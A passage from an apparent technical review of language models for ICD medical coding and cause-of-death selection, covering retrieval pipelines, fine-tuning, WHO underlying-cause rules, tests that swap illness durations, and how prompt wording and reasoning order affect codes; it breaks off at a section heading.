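These notes have about two codes each, while a hospital discharge summary often has more than ten. PLM-ICD was also trained on discharge summaries, so the test probably understates its performance. The pipeline also depended heavily on the choice of language model, scoring 0.35 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in place of GPT-4o, worse than the simple prompt.

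Baksi and colleagues note that MedCodER's wrong codes are often close in meaning to the right ones. In one of their examples, however, all three versions of the system they compared returned codes for knee conditions for a trigger finger.

### The ceiling on retrieval

If *r* is the share of right codes that reach the candidate list and *s* is the share of those that the model then selects, the share it gets right is

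recall = *r* × *s*

If the right code is among the candidates 90% of the time, and the model picks it 85% of the time when it is there, at most 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of the codes are right. Perfect selection would raise that only to 90%. Longer lists are more likely to include the right code, but they also give the model more wrong codes to choose from, so it may pick the right one less often when it is there.

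*KREL* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides the best measurements of both factors on the full classification. In its system, GPT-4o first rewrites the conditions in a record as search queries, for example "CKD stage 3b" as "Chronic kidney disease stage 3b". Software then uses these queries to search down the ICD tree. Unlike the 2023 method, it keeps up to 200 branches open at each level, so one poor match near the top is less likely to lose a code. A second model scores each candidate code against its query, and the system keeps at most 50 per record. Finally, GPT-4o reads the whole record with these candidates and some of the official coding rules, and must support each code it selects with a quotation from the record.

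The table follows the candidates through the pipeline on 61 discharge summaries from MDACE, a set of hospital notes with hand-assigned codes.

| Stage | Codes per record | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the tree | 467 | 0.73 | 0.01 |
| After re-scoring | 49 | 0.62 | 0.11 |
| After GPT-4o's selection | 10 | 0.53 | 0.48 |

GPT-4o kept 0.53 / 0.62, or about 85%, of the right codes it saw. A better model in the last step could raise precision a good deal, but recall would stay at about 0.62 unless the search improved. (The coding rules can add a few combination codes at the end, so the limit is not quite exact.)

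The search depends on the queries. When Chen and colleagues replaced GPT-4o's queries with terms from a standard tool for spotting medical words, recall fell from 0.53 to 0.19. The tree added little, since comparing each query directly with every code description found 71% of the right codes, compared with 73% using the tree. Leaving out the coding rules lowered F1 only from 0.51 to 0.49, because just 30 of the 541 right codes depended on them. KREL found 20 of those 30, while GPT-4o found six when it was prompted to reason step by step and its answers were put to a vote.

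KREL's overall F1 on MDACE was 0.51, and the best of the other language-model methods scored 0.32. The gap narrowed to 0.39 against 0.33 on 500 discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a large public collection of records from a Boston hospital. The limit of 50 candidates may be one reason. A MIMIC-IV summary has about 15 codes, compared with about nine in MDACE, so its list holds only three or four candidates for each correct code. Chen and colleagues don't report how many correct codes reached the list on MIMIC-IV, which would help test this explanation. They also left trained classifiers out of their comparison on the full classification.

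### Calling the language model only on hard cases

A trained classifier can also supply the candidates, and its confidence in some answers may be high enough that a language model would add nothing. Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues tested this on short Russian diagnoses in *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation* (November 2026). They trained a classifier on 8,552 diagnoses to produce ten candidate codes for each new one. A small additional model, the gate, then predicts whether calling a language model is likely to help. If not, the system uses the classifier's candidates, which another small model can reorder.

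| Method | Accuracy on 1,511 diagnoses | Share sent to a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 74.3% | 0% |
| Classifier, candidates reordered by a small model | 78.6% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B chooses from ten candidates every time | 80.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol answers without candidates | 81.0% | 100% |
| Gate decides when to ask Qwen | 82.1% | 32% |
| Gate and reordering combined | 83.2% | 32% |

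The ten candidates included the right code 93.05% of the time. Qwen reached 80.4% accuracy when it chose a code every time, so it was right in about 86% of the cases where the right code was among the candidates. This is very close to the invented example above.

Sending Qwen a third of the diagnoses worked better than sending it all of them. When Qwen received them all, it must have replaced more right answers than wrong ones among the diagnoses that the gate would have held back. The combined system got 33 more diagnoses right than GPT-5.6-Sol. Chance may account for some of that lead, but the system made about 480 language model calls instead of 1,511.

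The task was much easier than coding a hospital stay because each diagnosis was a short phrase with one answer, and the system predicted only the three-character category, such as M54 for back pain. American insurers would reject most of these three-character codes as incomplete. The gate must also be trained on past records with known codes, which most verbal autopsy programmes lack.

A system can also use the language model's own token probabilities to decide whether to accept its answer. Lv, Li and colleagues (*System Report for CCL25-Eval Task 8*) did this in their second-place entry to a 2025 competition on Chinese hospital records. They accepted the model's principal diagnosis, the condition chiefly responsible for the admission, whenever the average probability of its tokens was 1. Otherwise, software looked up the most similar past case, and if that case had a different code, a second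 model judged the record again with the past case as an example.

### Training the model on coded records

Developers can train a language model to produce the codes without being given candidates. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues compared prompting with two kinds of further training in two small open models, Qwen2.5 (1.5 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion).

In fine-tuning, the model learns from discharge summaries paired with the codes hospital coders assigned. This teaches it the answer format, the codes and how common each one is. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes eight answers for each record, software computes the F1 of each, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. In a variant, the training prompts also include some of the codes the model missed earlier, to focus the training on those.

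| Method, tested on MIMIC-IV | 1.5 billion, micro F1 | 4 billion, micro F1 | 4 billion, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of four prompts | 0.7% | 3.0% | 0.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 49.5% | 52.0% | 20.0% |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 53.3% | 58.6% | 20.6% |
| The same, with missed codes as hints | 53.8% | 58.7% | 21.2% |

PLM-ICD scored 59.6% and 23.7% on the same records. Training therefore closed nearly all of the gap on common codes and somewhat less of it on rare ones. The scores exclude the rarest codes, because the researchers dropped every code with fewer than ten examples in the training records.

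The prompting scores are weak evidence of what a good prompt can do. None of the four prompts included a list of codes, even in a separate test on the 50 most common codes, where a list would have taken a few lines. The best prompt scored 11.7% in that test, and fine-tuning raised the 4-billion-parameter model to 73.0%, but nobody knows how much of that gain a list alone would have produced. Some answers also failed because the model put its codes in the wrong place.

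The scores also don't carry over to larger models, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o a direct prompt without a list, and it reached an F1 of 0.31 on their 500 MIMIC-IV summaries, about ten times the small models' best prompted score. The samples and code sets differ, but not by enough to explain the gap. GPT-4o still scored far below what a trained classifier usually achieves on these records.

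Training also helps at least one larger model. In *Training a Large Language Model for Medical Coding* (2026), fine-tuning raised the F1 score of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 from 0.180 to 0.704 for exact ICD-10-CM codes. However, the training and test notes were both synthetic, and real records are messier.

Classifiers have kept improving too, though they still do poorly on rare codes. Cheng, Liesaputra and Trotman (2026), in *CoLa-ICD*, reached a micro F1 of 0.600 on a MIMIC-IV test that kept the rare codes. About three quarters of the 25,945 codes in that test had ten training examples or fewer, and the score on those was 0.204.

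### Frontier models on the full classification

Yock and colleagues tested stronger models on MIMIC-IV in September 2026 and sorted the results by how often each code appears in the training records. Some systems gave the model nine lookup tools, such as searching the alphabetical index, opening an entry in the tabular list or reading a section of the guidelines. The model chose which tool to use and when, and the software rejected any code that no search had returned. Another system used the workflow from *Code Like Humans*, which analyses the record, locates terms in the index, assigns codes and verifies them, always in that order.

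| System | Rare codes (up to 100 examples) | Uncommon (101 to 1,000) | Common (over 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLM-ICD | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, from memory | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, free use of tools | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.2, free use of tools | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, fixed workflow | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.61 |

Access to the manuals nearly doubled Opus's micro F1 on rare codes. With the fixed workflow, Opus scored more than twice as high as the classifier on those codes, but the classifier still led on common ones. Current models would probably score higher.

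The ranking changed on injuries. American rules often call for separate codes for the injury, its cause and the place where it happened, and the fixed workflow scored 0.01 to 0.03 on these codes. Opus with free use of the tools scored 0.28 to 0.36, and PLM-ICD scored 0.26 to 0.44. Of the codes that the tool-using models missed, 66% to 86% never appeared in their searches. A search based on the words in a record will struggle to find a code that the rules require but the record barely mentions. The prompt can help, but how much depends on the model. Removing the instruction to look for cause and place codes cut GPT-5.2's score on the common ones from 0.32 to 0.09 but barely changed Opus's.

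The classifier is better on common codes and language models on rare ones, so Yock and colleagues tried combining them by letting the models ask PLM-ICD for suggestions. This helped GPT-5.2 on rare codes but hurt Opus, which then focused on checking the suggestions and searched the index less.

*Tasks over Application Manuals* uses a stricter standard, under which a record is correct only if its whole set of codes is exactly right. GPT-5 had access to the official manuals, but none of four ways of using them got more than 1% of 1,000 records right. The best recall was 37%. Exact match is hard because the records average almost 13 codes, and a coder who got each code right 90% of the time, independently, would get only about a quarter of the records right. But a recall of 37% is also low. In 22 of the 25 failed attempts the researchers examined, GPT-5 chose the wrong term or family of codes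 early on and then followed the rules within it, much as GPT-4 took wrong branches of the tree in 2023.

Some of the errors are debatable. One patient in the study by Yock and colleagues had abdominal pain and a discharge diagnosis of colitis "vs." appendicitis. Opus looked up the rule for uncertain diagnoses in hospital patients, which is to code both as if confirmed, and both codes matched the reference. It also coded the patient's sleep apnoea, a long-standing condition listed in the history. This counted as an error because the hospital's coders had left it out, although Yock and colleagues consider Opus's reasoning defensible.

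## Can a prompt make the model order causes and events correctly?

A coder who has found all the right codes still has to decide which one comes first. Death statistics count one cause per death, and a hospital record has one principal diagnosis. Choosing either requires working out which condition led to which and when each began. LA-VA's prompt includes instructions on both. A prompt can state the official rule, although LA-VA's states it ambiguously. Testing whether the model follows the rule is harder, because a model can often reach the right label without ordering the causes or events.

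### The official rule for a death

WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* (2022) defines the underlying cause of death as the disease or injury that "initiated the train of morbid events leading directly to death", or the circumstances of the accident or violence that caused a fatal injury. This definition supports prevention because public health measures save lives by breaking that chain of events.

The rules apply to a death certificate, which a doctor normally fills in. Part 1 has four lines. The doctor writes the immediate cause on line (a), whatever caused it on line (b), and so on downwards. Part 2 is for other conditions that contributed to the death but were not in the chain. Each condition should have a duration, measured from its onset to the death. Here is an invented certificate for a woman with type 2 diabetes:

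| Line | Condition | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 1(a) | Pneumonia | 3 days |
| 1(b) | Renal (kidney) failure | 2 years |
| 1(c) | Diabetes | 15 years |

Pneumonia, Renal Failure and Diabetes are all labels on LA-VA's adult list. To choose between them, a coder follows up to eight steps to find the starting point of the chain (SP1 to SP8), then four more that can modify it (M1 to M4):

1. **SP1 and SP2** are for certificates with a single condition or a single used line, so they don't apply.
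2. **SP3** asks whether the first condition on the lowest used line, diabetes, could have caused everything above it. WHO lists the causal links that coders must reject, and neither diabetes causing renal failure nor diabetes causing pneumonia is among them. Coders must also reject a cause with a shorter duration than its supposed effect, but diabetes has the longest duration here. Diabetes becomes the provisional starting point, and the coder skips SP4 and SP5.
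3. **SP6** asks whether another condition on the certificate obviously caused the diabetes. Nothing did.
4. **SP7 and SP8** set aside vague conditions, such as respiratory failure, and conditions unlikely to kill, such as hearing loss. Diabetes is neither.
5. **M1 to M4** replace or refine the starting point in special cases, such as poisonings and deaths after surgery. None applies.

The underlying cause is diabetes, and pneumonia is only the immediate cause.

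These rules are more complicated than "choose the earliest cause". On one of WHO's example certificates, narrowed arteries throughout the body led to narrowed heart arteries, which led to a heart attack. The general artery disease is the starting point, but special instructions change the coder's choice to the narrowed heart arteries and then to the heart attack, so the last event in the chain becomes the underlying cause. If a certificate lists both tuberculosis and HIV, the coder combines them into HIV disease associated with tuberculosis, for which the closest label on LA-VA's list is AIDS.

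WHO concedes that some instructions may look wrong to a doctor, but tells countries to follow them so that their statistics remain comparable. CDC's manual for the older ICD-10 rules, *Instructions for Classification of Underlying and Multiple Causes of Death* (2021), calls the selection rules "somewhat arbitrary" and advises coders to ask the doctor who signed an unclear certificate. Medical knowledge alone will therefore not always lead a person or a model to the official answer.

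The order of conditions on a certificate matters too. In another of WHO's examples, the certificate lists pneumonia on one line, a hip fracture and heart failure as its causes on the next, and tripping on a carpet and coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed heart arteries) below those. If the doctor writes the hip fracture before the heart failure, the starting point is the trip. If the doctor writes the heart failure and the atherosclerosis first on their lines, the starting point is the atherosclerosis. On LA-VA's list, the first death would be labeled Falls and the second would get a heart label. The order a doctor writes conditions in carries information, but a grieving relative may mention the same conditions in any order.

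A verbal autopsy has no death certificate, so the model has to build the chain of events, as the doctor would, and then select a cause from it, as the coder would. WHO's steps cover only the selection.

The guide also forbids software from using lists or other prompts to guide recording or coding, because they "necessarily limit the range of diagnoses". Read literally, this rule would prevent a hospital from using a prompt like LA-VA's to fill in death certificates. Verbal autopsy is different because WHO publishes a target list of causes for it.

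### The same death under LA-VA's prompt

The numbered hierarchy in LA-VA's template puts the immediate mechanism first, so a reader who takes it as an order of priority will label the woman's death Pneumonia. A reader who follows the template's instruction to distinguish the primary underlying cause from complications will instead choose Diabetes.

The printed adult version shortens the line about complications to "Primary vs. complications". If the model received that wording, the word "underlying" appeared only in the second item of the hierarchy.

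The hierarchy may follow the death certificate, which also lists the immediate cause first, the underlying cause below it, and contributing conditions in a separate part. But a coder usually selects the underlying cause from the certificate's lowest line, whereas people normally read a numbered list of priorities from the top. Chen and McCormick may have meant the numbers only as an order for thinking about the case.

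The worked examples don't make clear whether the model should choose the immediate mechanism or the underlying cause. The man in the adult example had a heart attack, which is both. In the child example the label is Malaria rather than the coma that followed, but coma is not on the child list, so the example gives the model little guidance for cases where both conditions are listed.

A short, clearer instruction would tell the model to return the disease or injury that started the chain of events and to use the immediate mechanism only in the rationale. The prompt could then add the rule about durations and the main exceptions, such as HIV. This would remove the contradiction, though only a test could show how much it improved the labels.

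### The rule for a hospital stay

American hospitals instead record a principal diagnosis, the condition that, after investigation, turns out to be chiefly responsible for the admission. If the woman had been admitted with pneumonia and recovered, her principal diagnosis would have been pneumonia, with diabetes and renal failure as secondary diagnoses.

ICD-10-CM also requires coders to code a cause before its manifestation where the classification pairs the two, as it does for diabetic kidney disease. The coder gives E11.22, type 2 diabetes with diabetic chronic kidney disease, and then a code from N18 for the stage of the kidney disease. Because a note at N18 requires this order, the diabetes code would have come first even if the woman had come in because of her kidneys.

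This rule does not move diabetes above pneumonia, because the two are not a pair. A model told only to put causes before effects could easily make diabetes the principal diagnosis, which would be correct on her death certificate but not on her hospital bill.

Countries also disagree on which condition counts as the main one. *Coding mechanisms for main condition in ICD-11* (Quan, Steinum and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who comes in with upper abdominal pain that turns out to be caused by a heart attack. Three days later the patient has a stroke and stays for another month. The United States would record the heart attack as the main condition because it explains the admission. Canada would record the stroke because it used the most resources. A country that counted the initial complaint would record abdominal pain.

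The choice affects research as well as payment. Quan and colleagues point out that a count of heart failure admissions in Canadian data will miss patients who came in with heart failure but stayed longer for something else.

ICD-11 uses the reason for admission as understood at the end of the stay, and provides extension codes for the alternatives, which coders attach to the disease code. The last column of the table applies these extension codes to the woman with diabetes, assuming that she came in breathless and that dialysis accounted for most of the cost of her stay.

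| Extension code | Meaning | Quan and colleagues' patient | The woman with diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| XY0Y | Main condition (reason for admission, after study) | Heart attack | Pneumonia |
| XY7B | Main use of resources | Stroke | Renal failure |
| XY6E | Initial reason for admission | Upper abdominal pain | Breathlessness |

If she then died, her underlying cause of death would be diabetes, which does not appear in the last column. If a prompt requests "the main diagnosis", the model has to guess which of these is meant. The model was probably trained on records from several countries, so the prompt should state the definition as well as the term.

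Quan and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that no country yet recorded both the reason for admission and the main use of resources. Coding errors are easy to make, and their paper gives the abdominal pain as MD81.10 in one line and MD81.40 in the next.

### Software that already selects the cause

WHO's steps for selecting the underlying cause of death are explicit enough for a program to apply. DHIS2's *ICD 11 COD app user guide*, which documents an app for recording causes of death, describes a rule engine called DORIS that automates the selection. Iris, an older program, applies the ICD-10 rules in many countries and rejects certificates that are too complex for it, which human coders then handle.

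In *A deep artificial neural network based model for underlying cause of death*, which predates current language models, Falissard, Morgand and colleagues (2019) compared Iris with a neural network. They trained the network on about 8.55 million French death certificates from 2000 to 2015 and tested it on 80,000 others. Its inputs were the person's age and sex, the year of death, and the conditions on the certificate, given as ICD-10 codes arranged by line and position rather than in the doctor's words.

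| Method | Share of underlying causes correct |
|---|---|
| Iris, with rejected certificates counted as wrong | 74.5% |
| Iris, on the certificates it accepted | 92.5% |
| Neural network | 97.8% |

The two figures for Iris imply that it rejected about a fifth of the certificates (1 − 0.745 / 0.925 = 0.195). The network made far fewer errors than Iris, even on the certificates that Iris accepted.

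One of the sample certificates resembles the woman's. Its chain of causes runs from cardiac arrest back through acute coronary syndrome (a sudden blockage of blood flow to the heart) and kidney disease to diabetic nerve damage. Type 2 diabetes itself appears only in Part 2, but the reference answer is type 2 diabetes with multiple complications.

The network's inputs did not include durations. Swapping the durations of diabetes and renal failure on a certificate without changing the codes therefore could not change its answer, even where WHO's rules require a change. It was still right 97.8% of the time, presumably because doctors usually write the causal chain in the proper order, so the order of the lines provides most of the information. High accuracy on certificates is therefore weak evidence that a system reasons about time. Falissard and colleagues gave Iris the same inputs to make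 the comparison fair, which may have lowered its accuracy because the official rules use durations.

The network learned the French coding office's habits as well as WHO's rules. Falissard and colleagues included the year of death partly because coders' interpretation of the rules changes over time.

The principal diagnosis of a hospital stay has been harder for software to identify. In *Application of Clinical Department–Specific AI-Assisted Coding Using Taiwan Diagnosis-Related Groups* (Lu, Liou and colleagues, 2025), a neural network trained on about 110,000 discharge summaries proposed codes for 2,632 later stays at the same hospital. Its codes omitted the principal diagnosis in 743 stays, and in another 144 none of its codes matched the coder's. These failures made up 34% of the stays, and the share rose from 28% in February 2023 to 39% in April. Where the two disagreed, the coder rechecked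 the record and accepted the software's answer if it met the rules, so the comparison, if anything, favored the software.

These figures show how often the proposed codes included the principal diagnosis, not whether the software put it first. The payment categories are a better guide to that, because they depend mainly on the principal diagnosis. The software's codes put 752 stays in the categories for circulatory, hormonal and metabolic, or kidney and urinary disease, while the coders' codes put only 436 there. This could be because the software favoured long-standing illnesses, such as high blood pressure, diabetes and chronic kidney disease, over the illness that brought the patient in. It might also have missed the acute illness altogether.

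### What the timing of an illness decides

Timing can change both the code and the underlying cause. Renal failure that began two days before death is usually acute, while renal failure of two years is chronic, and they have separate codes. If the doctor writes only renal failure in Part 1 and diabetes in Part 2, renal failure is the provisional answer, and at step SP6 the coder checks it against WHO's list of obvious causes. Diabetes is on that list for chronic kidney disease and for renal failure of unspecified type, but not for acute renal failure. The underlying cause is therefore diabetes if the renal failure is chronic, and renal failure if it is acute.

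The order of two acute illnesses can matter in the same way. WHO counts a urinary infection as an obvious cause of acute renal failure unless there is any sign that the renal failure came first.

Coders also have to separate past illness from current illness. A stroke can impair swallowing, so that food or fluid enters the lungs and causes pneumonia. If the stroke happened a year or more before the death, WHO's guide codes it as late effects of stroke. Tuberculosis that the certificate describes as healed or inactive goes to a separate category for its after-effects, but chronic tuberculosis counts as active however long it has lasted. American hospital coding similarly uses I63 for a current stroke caused by a blockage, I69 for the lasting effects of a stroke, and Z86.73 for a past stroke that left none. A model that finds "stroke in 2019" in a patient's history and returns I63 has made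 a mistake about time, even though the code is valid and the record mentions a stroke.

LA-VA's list has only one label for stroke, so this mistake would not show up there. A short list makes labelling easier partly because it removes such distinctions.

For a hospital stay, the coder also needs to know whether a condition was present on admission or developed later. Quan and colleagues list ICD-11 extension codes for this: XY6M for present on admission, XY69 for developed afterwards and XY85 for cases where nobody can tell. A stroke can be the principal diagnosis if the patient arrived with it, but not if it happened on the third day, because then it was not the reason for admission.

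Records and interviews often give the date a disease was diagnosed, but WHO measures duration from its onset, which may be much earlier. Type 2 diabetes, for example, can go unnoticed for years. If a relative says that the kidneys failed ten years ago and that doctors found diabetes at the same time, a model that treats the diagnosis as the onset will conclude that neither came first.

LA-VA's prompt asks the model for a timeline that stays hidden, so nobody can compare it with the interview. A developer could instead have the model list each condition with its onset and a supporting sentence from the record, and software could check that the sentence occurs there.

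A natural way to score such a timeline is to calculate the share of event pairs that the model puts in the right order. A record with *n* events has *n*(*n* − 1) / 2 pairs, so a record with ten events has 45, and a model that ordered 44 of them correctly would score 98%. But if the one wrong pair was diabetes and renal failure, the model would still assign the wrong cause of death. It is therefore more informative to separately score the pairs that determine the label.

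### Whether the model followed the instruction

Including an instruction in a prompt doesn't show that the model followed it. In *Critique of impure reason*, a review of medical language models, Sim and Chen (2025) found very few studies that examined the logic behind a model's conclusion rather than just the conclusion. Most studies report accuracy on sets of questions, and a model can be right for reasons unrelated to the instruction. In many deaths there is also nothing to order, as when a woman dies of breast cancer and the interview mentions no other illness.

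Chen and McCormick's results for individual causes allow a rough check of whether GPT-5 treated the hierarchy as an order of priority and always named the immediate mechanism. If it did, it should have identified most true pneumonia deaths, because pneumonia was the mechanism in nearly all of them, and missed most deaths from AIDS and diabetes, which usually kill through a complication.

| True cause (adults) | Lowest accuracy at any site | Highest accuracy at any site | Expected if the model always named the mechanism |
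|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 12% | 38% | High |
| AIDS | 44% | 72% | Low |
| Diabetes | 6% | 45% | Low |
| Renal Failure | 36% | 72% | Unclear |

The pneumonia and AIDS results go against that reading. GPT-5 missed most pneumonia deaths and often named AIDS, even though people with AIDS commonly die of an infection. The diabetes results fit it better, particularly in Uttar Pradesh, where GPT-5 recognised 6% of diabetes deaths. But those results could also be explained by relatives not knowing about the diabetes or not mentioning it.

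A table of the labels GPT-5 gave for each true cause would help distinguish between these explanations. If it labelled most of the missed diabetes deaths as renal failure, stroke or heart attack, it was probably naming complications. Chen and McCormick report only the share of labels that were correct.

It is also somewhat unclear what counts as a correct answer. Chen and McCormick say that physicians certified the true causes under strict clinical criteria, but don't explain how the physicians chose between, say, pneumonia and diabetes when a patient had both. If they did not always choose the underlying cause, a model that followed WHO's rules perfectly would have some correct answers scored as wrong.

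In their study of deaths in Sierra Leone, Wen and colleagues avoided the contradiction by asking GPT-5 for the underlying cause, and its answers agreed well with the physicians'. A current model may therefore need no hierarchy if the prompt asks for the underlying cause. But the study kept only deaths on which two physicians had independently agreed, which probably removed many cases where the order of events was in doubt.

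### Swapping the durations

A more direct test is to change only the timing in a case and see whether the label changes as the rule requires. In the woman's case, the tester swaps two durations, so that diabetes has lasted 2 years and renal failure 15 years, and leaves everything else the same, including the 3 days of pneumonia.

WHO's steps now give a different underlying cause, renal failure. At SP3, diabetes can no longer have caused everything above it, because a condition that has lasted 2 years cannot have caused one that has lasted 15. The coder moves to SP4 and works down from the immediate cause. Renal failure can lead to pneumonia, so it becomes the provisional starting point. Diabetes, on the line below, is too recent to have caused the renal failure. At SP6, diabetes would normally count as an obvious cause of renal failure, but the coder must not apply that step when the provisional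 starting point has lasted longer than the supposed cause.

The answers to the two versions say much more together than either does alone:

| Original case | After the swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Renal Failure | The model used the durations as the rule requires |
| Diabetes | Diabetes | It relied on the general link between diabetes and kidney disease |
| Pneumonia | Pneumonia | It named the immediate mechanism |
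| Renal Failure | Diabetes | It chose the more recent of the long-standing illnesses |

An ordinary accuracy test would hardly distinguish the first two rows. Suppose diabetes is the older illness in 95 of 100 real deaths that involve both conditions. A model that ignores the durations and always answers Diabetes will be right 95 times. On 100 swapped pairs, the same model will get every original case right and every swapped case wrong, so it will get no complete pair right. A model that applies the rule correctly 90% of the time, independently in each version, will get both versions right in about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the pairs.

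The tester also needs to run each version several times to measure how often the label changes by chance, since GPT-5 did not always return the same code for identical records in Wen and colleagues' study. If the label changes in 70% of swapped cases and in 10% of identical reruns, the durations account for roughly 60 percentage points. Changes to some third label, such as Stroke, should not count in the model's favour.

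Some edits should leave the label alone, and these catch a model that responds to any change in the numbers:

| Edit to the woman's case | Label before | Correct label after |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the durations of diabetes and renal failure | Diabetes | Renal Failure |
| Shorten the diabetes from 15 years to 12 | Diabetes | Diabetes |
| Delete all the durations | Diabetes | Diabetes |
| Mention the renal failure before the diabetes in the relative's story | Diabetes | Diabetes |

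The answer survives the deletion because coders assume that there is no conflict when a duration is missing.

If the interview in a test case says that doctors diagnosed diabetes two years ago, a good clinician might reasonably suspect that it began much earlier and keep Diabetes as the label. The case should therefore give the onset or include an earlier normal blood test. The prompt should also state WHO's duration rule. Otherwise the test measures whether the model already knows the rule, and a model could fail through sound medical judgement.

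To find out what the prompt contributes, the tester would run the same pairs with three versions: LA-VA's template as printed, the template without the hierarchy, and a version that states WHO's definition and the duration rule. If all three did equally well, the model would be ordering causes and events without help from the instructions. If only the explicit version passed, the wording would matter a great deal. Even after 100 pairs without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3%.

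A developer could also have a rule engine such as DORIS choose the underlying cause. The language model would read the interview and fill in a certificate with each condition, its duration and its cause, and the engine would select from those entries. The duration rule would then apply every time, and a reviewer could see which date or causal link produced the label. But the engine would depend entirely on the certificate. In the woman's case, the renal failure had lasted 2 years, so if the model wrote 1 year for the diabetes instead of 15, the engine would return renal failure.

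## Does asking for reasoning or a rationale change the code?

LA-VA's prompt asks GPT-5 to think before it answers and to explain its answer afterwards. People often confuse these two requests with each other and with a third, which is to explain before answering. A prompt can ask a model to:

- reason first, in text the user may never see, and then give the label
- show a short rationale and then the label
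- show the label and then a short rationale

LA-VA combines the first and the last.

### What each order allows

Because each token depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it, a rationale written after the label cannot change the label. Write *x* for the prompt and record, *y* for the label and *r* for the rationale:

Label first: P(*y*, *r* | *x*) = P(*y* | *x*) × P(*r* | *x*, *y*)

Rationale first: P(*r*, *y* | *x*) = P(*r* | *x*) × P(*y* | *x*, *r*)

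The label depends only on the prompt and record in the first line, but in the second it also depends on whichever rationale the model wrote.

Asking for a rationale can make the correct code more or less likely. Suppose a model that answers directly gives Diabetes a probability of 0.45 for the woman with diabetes, renal failure and pneumonia. If it first writes a rationale that traces her illness back to its start, the probability rises to 0.90. If it writes one about her last three days, the probability falls to 0.10. A model that writes the first kind 70% of the time and the second kind otherwise will return Diabetes with a probability of 0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.66. If it writes the first kind only 30% of the time, the probability is 0.34, which is worse than answering directly.

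The request for a rationale is in the prompt, so it can change the code even when the rationale comes afterwards. Hospital records need several codes, and if the answer alternates codes and reasons, the reason for the first code can influence the second. The rule that only earlier text can influence a code assumes a model that writes from left to right. Diffusion language models refine a whole passage over several rounds, so they may settle the answer and the reasoning in a different order from the one on the page. *Thinking Out of Order* (2026) examines this possibility.

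LA-VA instructs the model to "think step-by-step (hide the chain-of-thought)". A model with no private reasoning can hardly do this, because it can only work through intermediate steps by writing them down. If it writes nothing before the label, it has answered directly. GPT-5 already generates reasoning tokens that the service hides from the user, so it would mostly do this without the instruction. The rest of the template may matter more, because GPT-5 can follow the instructions about timelines and complications in its hidden reasoning and draft the rationale there before giving the label.

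### Five prompts for the same notes

The most detailed comparison of prompts for diagnosis coding is in *Toward Reliable Clinical Coding with Language Models*, from October 2025. Its researchers had experts assign ICD-10-CM codes to 207 outpatient notes, two experts to each note, and tested twelve models on 120 of them. They compared five prompts:

1. **One line.** The model is a professional coder and must return codes in a set format.
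2. **Detailed instructions.** These include the MEAT principle, which asks whether the clinician monitored, evaluated, assessed or treated the condition.
3. **Step by step.** The model reasons before it answers.
4. **Key phrases first.** The model picks out the important clinical phrases, then codes them.
5. **Detailed instructions and step by step together.**

The table gives the F1 score, in per cent, for exactly matching codes in half of the models.

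| Model | One line | Detailed | Step by step | Key phrases first | Detailed and step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, version 1 | 39.8 | 47.9 | 47.4 | 42.3 | 55.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, version 2 | 43.0 | 45.7 | 40.5 | 42.6 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 41.6 | 36.0 | 27.0 | 40.7 | 27.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 35.3 | 34.4 | 33.3 | 34.2 | 34.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 12.3 | 23.1 | 15.7 | 24.4 | 21.8 |
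| Mistral Small | 26.9 | 19.3 | 22.1 | 29.8 | 29.1 |

The researchers conclude that prompt engineering benefits stronger models, and the two Sonnet rows fit that. But for the largest Llama model, none of the longer prompts beat the single-line prompt. Across all twelve models, the combined prompt was best for six, the key-phrase prompt for four and the single-line prompt for two. Step-by-step reasoning alone was never best, and it beat the single-line prompt for only six models.

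Comparing the detailed prompt with and without step-by-step reasoning shows the effect of reasoning more clearly than using the one-line prompt as a baseline, because the other four prompts also ask for a description of each code. Reasoning raised the score for nine of the twelve models and lowered it for three, with an average gain of two points. Version 1 of Sonnet gained 7.8 points and Haiku lost 8.9. With only 120 notes, some of the smaller differences are probably due to chance.

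The same researchers then added a checking step, because many wrong codes were close relatives of the right one. Software expands each code the model produced into a list of its siblings (codes under the same heading), its cousins (codes under the same grandparent heading) and codes linked to it in the alphabetical index. A model then rereads the note and picks from that list. In one case, the first model had coded left knee pain as M25.561, which is pain in the right knee. The list included the sibling M25.562, for the left knee, and the checking model chose it.

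Checking raised F1 from 41.6 to 47.2 for Haiku and from 24.8 to 29.4 for the classifier PLM-ICD, but made no difference for version 1 of Sonnet (55.6 before, 55.5 after). Fine-tuning Haiku on 67 notes raised its score from 41.6 to 56.9, and checking then added 0.7, so nearly all of the gain of up to 16 points that the paper's introduction credits to checking came from fine-tuning. A perfect choice from the expanded lists would have reached 67.3, so the checking model often failed to choose a correct code that was in the list.

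Reasoning did little to improve the checking itself. Given a list that always contained the right code and every kind of related code, version 2 of Sonnet chose correctly 77.3% of the time when it saw codes with descriptions. Step-by-step reasoning raised this to 78.9%, while just removing the codes and keeping the descriptions raised it to 82.2%. Reasoning improved accuracy for seven of the twelve models and lowered it for five.

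### Models that reason by themselves

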